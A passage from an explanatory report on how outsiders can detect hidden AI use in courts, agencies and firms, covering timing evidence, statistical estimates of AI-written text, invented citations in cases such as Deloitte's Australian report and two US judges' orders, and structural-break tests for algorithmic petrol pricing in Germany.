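Comparing the times at which different accounts or officials act can also help. Li found four Moltbook accounts that wrote 32% of all the comments collected in the first part of the study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded from this that one person controlled all four, but concedes that their comments were more varied in wording than usual, which counts against a single operator. If rulings signed by five referees in a benefits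 office regularly leave within seconds of each other, a single program may have produced them, or the referees may just share a mail system.

Timing evidence from online markets has a similar problem, because an account may not correspond to a person or a firm. *Manufactured Authenticity* covers Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a tradable cryptocurrency token in seconds. The study examined 50,895 wallets (accounts that hold cryptocurrency) that had each launched at least 15 tokens. For each wallet, it reports the entropy of the launch hours, the median gap between launches, the share of launches on weekends and the most launches in a single day.

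The researchers used these measures only to describe the wallets, not to sort them into groups, and had no wallets known to be automated on which to test the measures. This caution seems right, because one operator can control many wallets. If a program launched a token every hour and picked one of ten wallets at random each time, each wallet would have a coefficient of about 0.95, almost the same as if its launches came at random times.

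### Time stamps that outsiders can get

Replies to letters and emails provide the most useful times, because the recipient knows both when they sent the question and when the answer arrived. The recipient's mail server also records an email's arrival to the second. One person's correspondence rarely reveals a pattern, so an investigator would have to pool messages from many people.

Courts and regulators often record the time their systems accepted a filing, and the filer cannot easily alter that time. But filings cluster before deadlines, and if the system closes at night, even a fully automated filer will appear to work only during office hours.

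When an organization publishes its software, outsiders can look at its code commits, which are saved changes to a program. Git, the usual tool for saving them, takes the time of each commit from the programmer's computer, where anyone can change it. The time a commit reached a public hosting site is more reliable, but a programmer may upload a week's work at once.

Published decisions are the most relevant records for working out who decides, but their timing is often the least precise. Many show only a date, which rules out analysis by hour, although the share issued at weekends may still be worth checking. The date may also be when the decision was published rather than when it was made.

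All these times show when something left the organization or reached somebody else, not when a person or software decided it. A referee may finish a ruling at 3 p.m. and the mail system may not send it until 2 a.m. Software may also decide a case at 2 a.m. and hold the letter until the office opens.

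## Estimating how much of an institution's writing is AI-written

Language models use certain words and phrases more often than people do, so outsiders can estimate the fraction of the text in an organization's letters, rulings or press releases that a language model wrote or substantially changed (the *AI-written share*). The estimate can be fairly accurate for a large body of documents even when nobody can tell which of them AI wrote. Holding a letter back until the office opens doesn't affect the estimate, because it changes the letter's time stamp but not its wording.

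### Government, court and corporate text in 2026

Most government writing still seems to come from people. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages saved between 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that by the end of that period 5.8% of pages on .gov addresses, which belong to American public bodies, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, up from 2.5% in early 2024. The figure was 29.5% for .com pages and about 24% for the web as a whole.

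*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) examined 3,068 official documents from ten American and Chinese sources using Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a document AI wrote. In 2021 the scores were near zero for every source. In the first four months of 2026 they averaged 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, with wide uncertainty ranges (1–11% and 2–12%). Two of the highest Chinese scores were 13% for the country's internet regulator and 11% for its science ministry. A US Army journal reached 10%. AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules, showed no sign of AI writing. Neither did news releases from the White House science office, but the sample contained only five of them from 2026. The company behind Pangram helped pay for the study, so checking the results with another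 company's detector would be useful.

Estimates can depend heavily on whether a detector scores whole documents or separate paragraphs. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector classified 2.1% of written statements to the British Parliament in early 2026 as AI-generated when it scored each statement as a whole. The figure rose to 15.5% when the researchers scored paragraphs separately and counted every statement with at least one paragraph classified as AI-generated. For motions in the Swedish parliament's 2025–26 session, the two figures were 6.5% and 9.4%. The researchers also searched the texts for the names of common AI tools and found no disclosures of their use.

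Part of the gap between the two British figures is probably real, since an aide may use AI for only a paragraph or two. But counting by paragraph also gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of human paragraphs, it will flag about 11% of human-written statements with twelve paragraphs. Suvanto and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring paragraphs the detector was unsure about, but it still flagged 2.4% of British statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

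Some of the clearest figures from American courts are for documents that people file rather than those that judges write. Shah and Levy's *Pro Se Automation* covers a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share flagged as containing AI text rose from essentially zero before AI tools were available to more than 18% in 2026. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) covers complaints by people without lawyers in two large categories of case. Among those written since ChatGPT's release without a standard court form, it puts the AI-flagged share at 13.9%, after subtracting the rate at which the same test flags older complaints. A judge who quotes an AI-written complaint brings its wording into the ruling, so an investigator who wants to know whether a court uses AI should remove quotations from its rulings before measuring them.

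Recent evidence on companies is cruder. The financial magazine Barron's counted documents from large American companies that used the construction "it's not X, it's Y", which many readers associate with ChatGPT. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that the count rose from 49 in 2023 to 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. Two of the companies said their communications teams use AI assistance, but the brokerage Schwab said a person wrote the sentence Barron's had found. The increase suggests that AI writing is spreading, but estimating the share of AI-written text would require knowing how often people and models each use the phrase.

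### The mixture method

Researchers at Stanford University developed a way to make that conversion for many words at once. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, treat a body of documents as a mixture of human and AI text in unknown proportions. The method has four steps:

1. Collect documents of the same kind from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when almost nobody used a language model to write them.
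2. Have a language model write its own versions of such documents.
3. Measure how often each word appears in the human sentences and in the AI sentences.
4. Find the AI-written share, called α, that best explains how often the words appear in new documents.

The last step is easiest to see with a single word. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of the sentences in a benefits office's old letters and in 6% of the sentences that a model writes when asked for similar letters. In the office's new letters, it appears in 2% of sentences. If people wrote a fraction 1 − α of the new sentences and a model wrote the rest, then:

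(1 − α) × 1% + α × 6% = 2%

The solution is α = 0.2, so the AI-written share is 20%.

One word is a poor basis for an estimate, because the office may have had some other reason to start writing "crucial". The full method uses many words. For each new sentence *x*, it calculates the probability P(*x*) of that sentence's words under the human frequencies and the probability Q(*x*) under the AI frequencies. It then chooses the α that makes the whole collection of sentences most probable, by maximizing:

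Σ log [(1 − α) × P(*x*) + α × Q(*x*)]

Some words are especially informative for estimating how much text is AI-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) examined peer reviews for a large AI conference held in 2024. A sentence in those reviews was 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable" as one in earlier reviews, 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous".

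### Results from four kinds of writing

Liang and colleagues applied the method to corporate press releases, LinkedIn job postings, press releases by United Nations country teams, and American consumers' complaints about financial companies. The last column of the table shows the method's estimates for text that people certainly wrote, for which the correct estimate is zero.

| Text | Documents | Data end | Estimated AI-written share | Estimate for human text |
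|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 687,241 | August 2024 | About 18% | 1.8% |
| Corporate press releases | 537,413 | September 2024 | Up to 24%, depending on the distributor | 2.1–2.9% |
| Job postings | 304.3 million | October 2023 | Just under 10% at small firms; 3–4% overall | 0–2% |
| UN press releases | 15,919 | September 2024 | About 14% | 2.5% |

Small firms founded after 2015 had an AI-written share of 14.1% in their job postings, compared with 4.0% for those founded before 1980. One organization may therefore be a poor baseline for another, even in the same line of business.

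To test the method, the researchers mixed human-written documents from before ChatGPT with AI-generated ones in known proportions, from 0% to 25% AI. The estimates for complaints and press releases were always too high, by at most 3.3 percentage points. If the method overestimated by similar amounts on the real documents, the true shares would be about 16% for complaints, 21% for the press releases with the highest estimate and 11% for the UN.

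Liang and colleagues nevertheless suggest reading their results as a lower bound, because the method cannot reliably detect AI text that a person has heavily edited. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the tests measure only one of them. The researchers generated the AI text in the test mixtures themselves, so the tests do not show how well the method works on text produced with real press officers' prompts and edits.

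### The apparent plateau

In all four kinds of writing, the estimated AI-written share rose quickly after ChatGPT's release, then slowed or stopped rising. For consumer complaints, it rose from 1.5%, all false positives, to 15.3% by August 2023, then rose only 2.4 points in the following year. For press releases on one distributor's site, it peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% nine months later.

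Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. Most people and firms inclined to use AI for this kind of writing may already have been doing so. Or AI use may have kept growing, but newer models or more skillful users produced text that the method could no longer distinguish from human writing.

The researchers partly checked the second possibility by repeating the press-release analysis with AI samples from newer models, including a version of GPT-4 released in August 2024. The estimates were only slightly higher, and the curve had the same shape. This is some evidence that the method was not missing text from newer models, but it does not rule out better editing by users.

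Later measurements make lasting saturation look unlikely, at least in other kinds of writing. The proportion of Swedish motions with at least one AI-generated paragraph rose from 4.1% in the 2023–24 session to 9.4% two years later. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the proportion of web pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. However, their figure covers all pages online, including older ones that people wrote, so it can keep rising for some time after the AI-written share of new pages levels off. They cite research by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English-language articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

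### Excess vocabulary

Generating AI samples requires guessing which model an organization uses and how its staff prompt it. Kobak and colleagues avoided this guess in their study of biomedical abstracts by looking only at how word use changed over time. Their *excess-vocabulary* method projects each word's frequency from earlier trends and compares it with the word's actual frequency.

Suppose that, based on past years, we would expect 1% of an office's letters to contain the word "underscores", but 4% do. If AI is responsible for the difference, it was used in at least about 3% of the letters. This is only a minimum, and the true share could be far higher, because a model doesn't use "underscores" in every letter. Combining several words can raise the minimum. The mixture method can estimate the share itself because its AI samples show how often a model uses each word.

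Without AI samples, it is also harder to rule out other causes of a change in vocabulary. The word "pandemic" became much more common in 2020 because of COVID-19. A benefits office may start using a new word because the law changed or because a new director rewrote the standard letters. An investigator can guard against this by ignoring words tied to a subject and counting only style words, such as "meticulous", that a change in the law would not require.

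### Classifiers that judge one document at a time

A *document classifier*, such as Pangram, estimates whether AI wrote a single text, or how much of it. Researchers can use the proportion of documents it flags as an estimate of AI use across a whole collection. Russell and colleagues, cited by Visokay and colleagues, audited 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025 and detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local papers.

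The proportion flagged is not the same as the AI-written share, because a classifier misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them:

share = (proportion flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The equation that estimates the share of AI-written text from how often the word "crucial" appears also works with how often a classifier flags documents. If a classifier flags 5% of an agency's documents, catches 80% of AI-written documents and wrongly flags 3% of human-written ones, the estimated AI-written share is 2.6%, and more than half of the flagged documents are human-written.

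Correcting for false positives matters most where AI writing is rare. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pangram found AI text in 105 of 32,516 financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024, or about 0.3%. A false positive rate of one in a thousand would account for almost a third of those, and a rate of three in a thousand would account for nearly all.

A classifier's error rates also vary with the kind of text, so an investigator cannot simply use the developer's figures. Visokay and colleagues found that one of their two classifiers had a lower false positive rate than the other on government and university pages, but a higher one on commercial pages. They estimated these rates largely from pages saved before 2022. An outside investigator can do the same with an office's old letters, if there are enough of them.

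Even this baseline can change from year to year. The classifier used by Suvanto and colleagues flagged 2.4% of British parliamentary statements in 2021 and 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. With around 800 statements a year, the difference could easily be chance, or the statements could have changed in some way unrelated to AI. So a rise of one percentage point in a parliament's figures is too small to rely on as evidence of AI use.

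Some classifiers can recognize individual AI texts but are poor at estimating what share of a collection is AI-written. In tests described in Liang's dissertation, several older classifiers gave almost the same estimate whatever proportion of the sentences AI had written. On the same kind of peer reviews, the mixture method was within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. More recent classifiers seem much better, and with a careful correction the two approaches should give similar estimates.

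### Why nobody can attribute a single document

In the benefits office where "crucial" appears in 2% of new sentences, the AI-written share is 20%. Of every 1,000 sentences, 20 contain the word, 12 written by a model and 8 by people. A sentence with "crucial" therefore has a 60% chance of being AI-written, which is too low to justify accusing anyone. A sentence without the word still has a 19% chance.

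The estimate of the total is much more certain because the errors on individual sentences largely cancel out. In 100,000 sentences, the number containing "crucial" would usually fall between about 1,900 and 2,100, which puts the AI-written share between roughly 18% and 22%. A pollster can similarly estimate how a city will vote from its residents' ages without knowing how any one of them will vote.

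An outsider studying a benefits office will have far fewer sentences. Three hundred letters of 30 sentences each would give 9,000, and an estimate from one word would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Using many words would narrow the margin. But sentences in the same letter tend to come from the same writer, so they give less information than sentences from different letters, and boilerplate would reduce the useful text further. A few hundred letters should be enough to detect a rise in the share of AI-written text from zero to half, but perhaps not from 5% to 10%.

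Good classifiers use far more than one word and can classify most single documents correctly. Pangram has been credited with exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, according to Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026). But in October 2026 the Caine Prize, an award for African writing, put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, say nobody has reached a firm conclusion. Outsiders with only the text may never be able to settle such a dispute unless they find something like a leftover chatbot phrase.

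Detectors can also make most of their errors on certain groups of writers. Liang tested seven detectors and found that they wrongly labeled more than half of the essays from an English exam for non-native speakers as AI-generated, but were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren. If an office's staff mostly write in a second language, an uncorrected classifier could indicate widespread AI use where there was none. The mixture method is less prone to this problem because it uses the office's own earlier documents as its baseline for human writing.

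### Changing models and changing people

All these methods rely on human writing staying much as it was before ChatGPT, and most also rely on AI writing resembling the samples, but both kinds of writing can change.

Suppose a new model uses "crucial" in 4% of its sentences rather than 6%, and the benefits office increases its AI-written share from 20% to 30%. The word then appears in 1.9% of the office's sentences. An investigator who still relies on samples from the old model would calculate a share of 18% and conclude that AI use had leveled off or fallen slightly.

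Generating new samples as new models come out fixes this, but it can distort a trend in the opposite direction. Suvanto and colleagues trained their detector on text from recent models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini. It may recognize AI writing from 2026 better than AI writing from 2023, which would make the rise over those years look larger than it was. Samples from the models available in each year would give a fairer comparison.

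People who read AI text all day may also start to use words that are common in it, even if they never use a chatbot. If the office's human writers came to use "crucial" in 1.5% of their sentences, the calculation would give an AI-written share of 10% even if the office used no AI. This effect is hard to measure from written text, because AI may have written some of that text. Transcripts of unscripted speech, such as questioning at a hearing, would be a useful check. If the use of "crucial" rose by the same amount there, people had probably picked up the word themselves.

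*AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) applies the mixture approach to scientific papers and estimates AI-written shares above zero even before 2023, which it attributes to standardized academic phrasing and to earlier tools such as grammar checkers. The paper therefore compares scientists with their own earlier work, so that someone who always wrote like a chatbot isn't counted as a new AI user. An investigator could likewise compare a referee's rulings with earlier ones signed by the same referee. This corrects for lasting habits of style but not for a fashion the referee has picked up since, and the paper acknowledges that some confusion of this kind may remain.

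A sudden change is stronger evidence of AI use than a slow one, because new words usually spread through a profession over years. If the estimated share of AI-written text at an office jumps from 2% to 40% in the month after it signs a contract for a drafting tool, while similar offices show no change, changing fashions in word choice are a poor explanation.

### Who decided what the document says

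Even a perfectly accurate share would measure only how much of the wording came from AI. A referee might hear an appeal, decide that the claimant left the job without good cause, type one line saying so and have a model expand it to three pages. Almost all of the ruling would be AI-written, although a person made the decision. Liang tested the mixture method on peer reviews that a model had expanded from an outline, and text like this should count toward the AI-written share even if a person made every judgment in it.

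Measuring parts of a document separately can help a little. If AI text appears only in the summary of the hearing, the office probably uses a drafting tool. If it also appears in the reasons for the ruling, the model may have had more influence, but the referee's one line would produce the same result. An office that automates its decisions without a language model, as South Africa did with its grant checks, could have no AI-written text at all.

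Official publications are often even further removed from decisions. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that their scores may reflect how a bureaucracy produces documents more than what senior policymakers do. One of the texts from China's internet regulator that Pangram scored as entirely AI-generated is a commentary praising new rules on digital services for foreign visitors. Eleven government departments had already issued the rules, and the commentary's score does not show how the departments decided on them.

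## Finding accidental traces of undisclosed AI use

Word frequencies can show that an office uses AI, but not which letters AI wrote. An accidental trace, left when somebody copies a model's output without checking or cleaning it up, can identify a single AI-assisted document almost for certain, but it's a poor guide to how many others there are. Such traces are different from the phrases an investigator might plant in a test request.

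### Three kinds of trace

*Leftover phrases* come from the chatbot's side of a conversation. Suppose a benefits office's letter to a claimant ends with an offer to make the tone firmer. The offer makes sense as a reply to the employee who asked for the letter, but not as a message to the claimant. A person writing alone would have no reason to include it, but a human colleague who helped with the draft might. A sentence in which the writer claims to be a language model is therefore better evidence. The investigator should also rule out quotation, since a report about chatbots may quote many such phrases.

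*Invented citations and quotations* arise because a language model can produce a plausible reference without looking anything up. It may combine a real author, a real publisher and a likely title into a citation for a book that nobody wrote. People make citation errors too, but they usually get a detail of a real source wrong, such as the year or page number. A person who invented a court decision, with parties and quotations, would normally be trying to deceive. Misdescribing a real decision is much weaker evidence of AI use, because careless lawyers made that mistake long before chatbots existed.

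*Tool markers* are traces that AI tools leave in links and files. ChatGPT, for example, tags many of the links it provides so that the destination website can identify where the visitor came from. Some image generators write their names into a file's hidden data. Hardly anyone would add such a marker by hand, but a tagged link may show only that an employee found a web page through ChatGPT and then wrote the document unaided.

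### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. Emails and letters that the department released under freedom-of-information law (DEWR, 2025) show that a welfare academic noticed errors in Deloitte's report and told a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on the report.

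The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. She confirmed that neither existed, though she had published blog posts with similar titles. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that the alleged errors also included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The report also gave the right journal, year and issue for an article by Terry Carney but the wrong title, which is weaker evidence of AI use because a hurried person might have made the same mistake.

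Deloitte told Australia's finance department in September that it had used generative AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR objected that it had agreed to the use of AI only for analyzing computer code, and that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. It demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587.11. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

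In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm stood by its findings and recommendations. The case therefore shows that Deloitte used AI and failed to check its references, but not that AI reached any of the conclusions. Deloitte supplied the account of what AI did, and the academic who spotted the errors could not have tested that account from the report alone.

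### Rulings by two federal judges

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in an investors' lawsuit against CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors, which Grassley (2025) summarizes. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, quoted passages that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated how some of those cases had ended. Neals withdrew the opinion.

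In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order and replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked him to correct it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* says the errors in the two judges' orders included misquoted state law and references to people who had no part in the case.

Wingate at first called his order's mistakes "clerical". Both judges gave a fuller explanation in October, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to them. Neals (2025) said that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his rules. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". In both accounts, staff published an early draft without the usual review. Neals has since written down his ban on generative AI, and Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft.

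The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges signed the final rulings. A judge may have signed a faulty order without examining it, which would be nominal approval, or an employee may have posted the wrong file, which would be an office mistake. Neither letter indicates whether the judge had read the order before it went out, and the invented quotations would look the same in either case.

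### The summer reading list

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list of 15 books. Only five of the titles were real, according to KPBS (2025). The others included a climate novel falsely attributed to Isabel Allende. NPR reported that a reader's photograph of the list caused anger on social media. In *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, the writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted to 404 Media that he had used AI. He had not checked the results. Bauder (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the content distributor King Features fired him.

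The Sun-Times had licensed the list from King Features, so the AI use took place outside the newspaper. An invented reference in a benefits office's publication might also come from a consultant. The fake titles are better evidence of weak checking at the newspaper, because an editor who looked up a few books on the list would probably have found one that didn't exist. Two newspapers ran the list, so an investigator counting affected newspapers would count Buscaglia's one mistake twice.

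### How cases enter Charlotin's database

People have documented invented citations most thoroughly in court cases. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court and tribunal decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. The list held 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data.

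A case qualifies if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some rulings whose judges allegedly used AI. Readers send him many of the cases. A fabrication reaches the list only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin or a reader finds that decision.

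Totals vary by source. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, 889 on the legal research service Lexis and 797 on its competitor Westlaw.

Of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, 466 list the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Courts in many of these cases probably inferred AI use from the fabrication itself. The inference is reasonable, but it means nobody can use the database to measure how often people invent citations without AI.

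### Invented cases in official decisions

Most entries concern people who argue cases rather than those who decide them. In 885 of the American entries, the party had no lawyer. The few entries about decision-makers are more relevant to hidden automation, and several of the strongest are from 2026.

In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Charlotin counts four invented cases and one invented scholarly work among them. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order containing two invented cases, and Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. India's Supreme Court is examining an unproven allegation that all but two of the judgments a Mumbai tribunal cited in an insolvency ruling were unverifiable.

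An invented case in a ruling does not prove that the court used AI. American judges often sign orders that one side's lawyers drafted, so the fabrication can come from a lawyer's chatbot. An investigator should first search the parties' filings for the same citation.

Prosecutors have made similar mistakes. HeadTopics' *CPS Prosecutor Cites Fictitious AI Case in High Court Rape Trial* describes how a senior lawyer at Britain's Crown Prosecution Service cited a nonexistent precedent she had found in an AI-generated answer while searching the internet. The judges found her explanation unsatisfactory but accepted that the error had not changed the outcome. The service had already admitted in July to citing invented cases in an extradition appeal. An employee may pick up such a citation from an ordinary search engine without opening a chatbot.

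No official count exists for England and Wales. Journalists at The Guardian found at least 25 cases there in 2026, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*. In one case, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's personal statement.

### What a count of traces can establish

Accidental traces have a very low false positive rate and low sensitivity. Suppose outsiders find a trace in 0.5% of AI-assisted rulings and mistakenly see one in 0.001% of rulings that people wrote alone. The likelihood ratio is 500, so a trace is strong evidence that the ruling containing it was AI-assisted, but outsiders would miss 199 of every 200 AI-assisted rulings.

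The number of traces found depends on several quantities that outsiders rarely know:

traces found = rulings × AI-assisted share × chance of leaving a trace × chance that somebody notices

Suppose a benefits office issues 10,000 rulings a year and readers find traces in ten. Each row of the table would produce that result on average.

| Chance that an AI-assisted ruling contains a trace | Chance that somebody notices it | AI-assisted rulings | Share of all rulings |
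|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 200 | 2% |
| 2% | 25% | 2,000 | 20% |
| 1% | 12.5% | 8,000 | 80% |

If all ten traces are genuine, AI helped with at least ten rulings, or 0.1% of the total. We can infer almost nothing from the count alone about how far the true figure exceeds that minimum. Luck adds much less uncertainty than the unknown chances do. Ten finds would be unsurprising if the expected number were anywhere from about 5 to 18, whereas the rows of the table differ by a factor of 40.

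Finding no traces is weak evidence too. With 300 of the office's rulings and the chances in the middle row, an outsider would have a 22% probability of finding no traces even if AI helped with every ruling.

Traces should also be easier to find in courts than in most other organizations. A defendant's lawyer has a strong reason to look up the cases cited in a ruling. A benefits claimant may lack the time or training to check a decision letter, and the letter may contain few citations for a model to invent.

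An investigator is more likely to find these traces by checking every citation in a random sample of documents. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking citations to American cases. But databases can contain errors too. According to UNC Law Library, Lexis and Westlaw both briefly included the text of a fake case in 2023, after a judge attached it to his decision punishing the lawyers who had cited it.

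Statistical detectors can help investigators choose which documents to check. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, used them to pick out suspicious papers for its 2026 meeting, but said it would act against a paper only if a human reviewer found concrete evidence such as invented references. Someone investigating a benefits office could sensibly adopt the same rule.

### Whether traces are becoming rarer

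The number of court cases is still rising, though perhaps no longer accelerating. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that Charlotin's database had 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, about 96 a month, compared with 526 from all of 2025. Between early June and 10 October, the American total grew by 434, or about 100 a month. Some of these additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

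Lawyers' use of AI seems to have grown over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing faster than the number of cases, each AI-assisted filing may now be less likely to end up in the database. Better models, more careful users, or judges who no longer write about every fake citation could each explain this.

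Models still invent cases. Of 3,609 errors in an analysis that Legal Reader describes, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. In November 2026, WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reported on a lawyer who had cited four invented cases and misrepresented seven real ones. A state bar association official said the misuse of real cases struck him as different. If misrepresentation replaces invention, traces of AI use will be harder to notice. They will also be weaker evidence, because people misread cases too.

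Automatic citation checkers create another difficulty. An office that runs one on every ruling may publish no invented citations even if nobody reads the rulings. The absence of invented citations would then be very weak evidence that a person reviewed the decision.

### What a trace shows about human review

A chatbot's offer to revise the text, left in a one-page letter, is strong evidence that nobody read the final version carefully. An invented citation is weaker evidence, because a referee may study the reasoning closely but trust the footnotes. It shows that nobody looked up that source, or that somebody did and ignored the result. A hidden tag in a link is not evidence of missing review, because even a careful reader wouldn't see it.

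A person may have made a decision even if nobody read the letter announcing it. The Quebec arbitrator, for example, might have reached a conclusion and then used AI to look for authorities that supported it.

A repeated mistake can reveal more than an isolated one. One careless employee could explain an invented case in a single ruling from a benefits office. But if the same invented case appears in rulings signed by a dozen referees over several months, the referees are probably using a shared template or drafting tool, and none of them is checking that citation.

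## Inferring pricing algorithms from market prices

Pricing software outputs only numbers, so it leaves no odd phrases or invented citations to find. But sellers have to show their prices to customers, which lets outsiders collect them in bulk. Economists have used these prices to infer which businesses let software set them.

### Finding the week a petrol station changed its habits

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to a public database almost as soon as they make them. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used reports from 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018 to study whether pricing software weakens competition. They did not know which stations used such software, since fuel retailers and software suppliers tend to keep this secret. Suppliers advertised programs that reacted quickly to rivals and to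 changes in demand, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing had abruptly changed.

They measured three things for each station every week: how many times a day it changed its price, the average size of the changes, and how long it took to respond when a rival changed its price. They then looked for a structural break in each series, meaning a date at which its statistical behavior changes. The procedure has four steps:

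1. Take one station and one measure, and suppose that the station's behavior changed in a particular week.
2. Calculate an F-statistic, which is high if separate averages for the periods before and after that week fit the data much better than a single average.
3. Repeat this for every week and keep the week with the highest F-statistic.
4. Do the same for the other two measures, and count the station as an adopter if at least two of its three breaks fall within four weeks of each other.

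The table shows a simple version of the calculation for an invented station over just eight weeks.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price changes per day | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| F-statistic for a break at the start of the week | – | 0.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The strongest break is in week 5, when the station went from about six price changes a day to about nine. With one average for all eight weeks, the squared deviations add up to 22. With separate averages of 6 and 9, they add up to 4. The F-statistic is (22 − 4) ÷ (4 ÷ 6) = 27, where the 6 is the eight weeks minus the two averages. Trying every week makes a high value more likely to occur by chance, so the test requires a higher F-statistic for statistical significance than it would for a date chosen in advance.

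Suppose this break falls in early June 2017 in the station's full three-year record. Two weeks later, its response time drops from 70 minutes to 40. The size of its price changes had shifted in August 2016. The station counts as an adopter because of the two breaks in June. If its response time had dropped in October instead, it would not count.

### What the test found

A break in a single measure was very weak evidence of algorithmic pricing, because 13,133 stations (82%) had at least one. Requiring two breaks within four weeks cut the number to 3,323, which is 21% of the 16,027 stations, not about 30% as the draft's introduction states.

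Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six a day to nine, on average, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. A person could easily manage either, so the evidence for software comes from the timing of the breaks. Over half of the flagged stations changed their pricing in the spring or summer of 2017. According to a German trade magazine, software from the Danish company a2i became available to the country's stations that summer.

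The researchers revised the method before publication. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarized the accepted version in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The table compares the accepted version with the draft. A station's margin is what it earns per liter over the wholesale price, after tax.

| | January 2021 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Number of price changes; their average size; response time to rivals | Number of price changes; response time to rivals; response to crude oil prices; response to local weather |
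| Breaks needed within four weeks | Two of three | Two of four |
| Stations flagged | 21% | About 20% |
| Average rise in margins after adoption | 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where every station in the market adopted | 38%, in two-station markets | Almost 40%, in markets with two or three stations |

Dropping the size of price changes as a measure was probably sensible. Just over 20% of its breaks fell in the spring and summer of 2017, only slightly more than the 17% expected if they were spread evenly over the three years.

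In both versions, margins rose only where stations had competitors. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the final paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues, adds in its abstract that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. The researchers take this as a sign that the software weakened competition, since a program that only predicted demand better should have helped isolated stations too.

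The size of the effect is less certain, since the estimated average rise in margins went from 9% to about 15% between the two versions. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites the 2024 paper for a 28% rise in two-station markets, a figure that probably comes from an older draft.

### Why the researchers looked at brands

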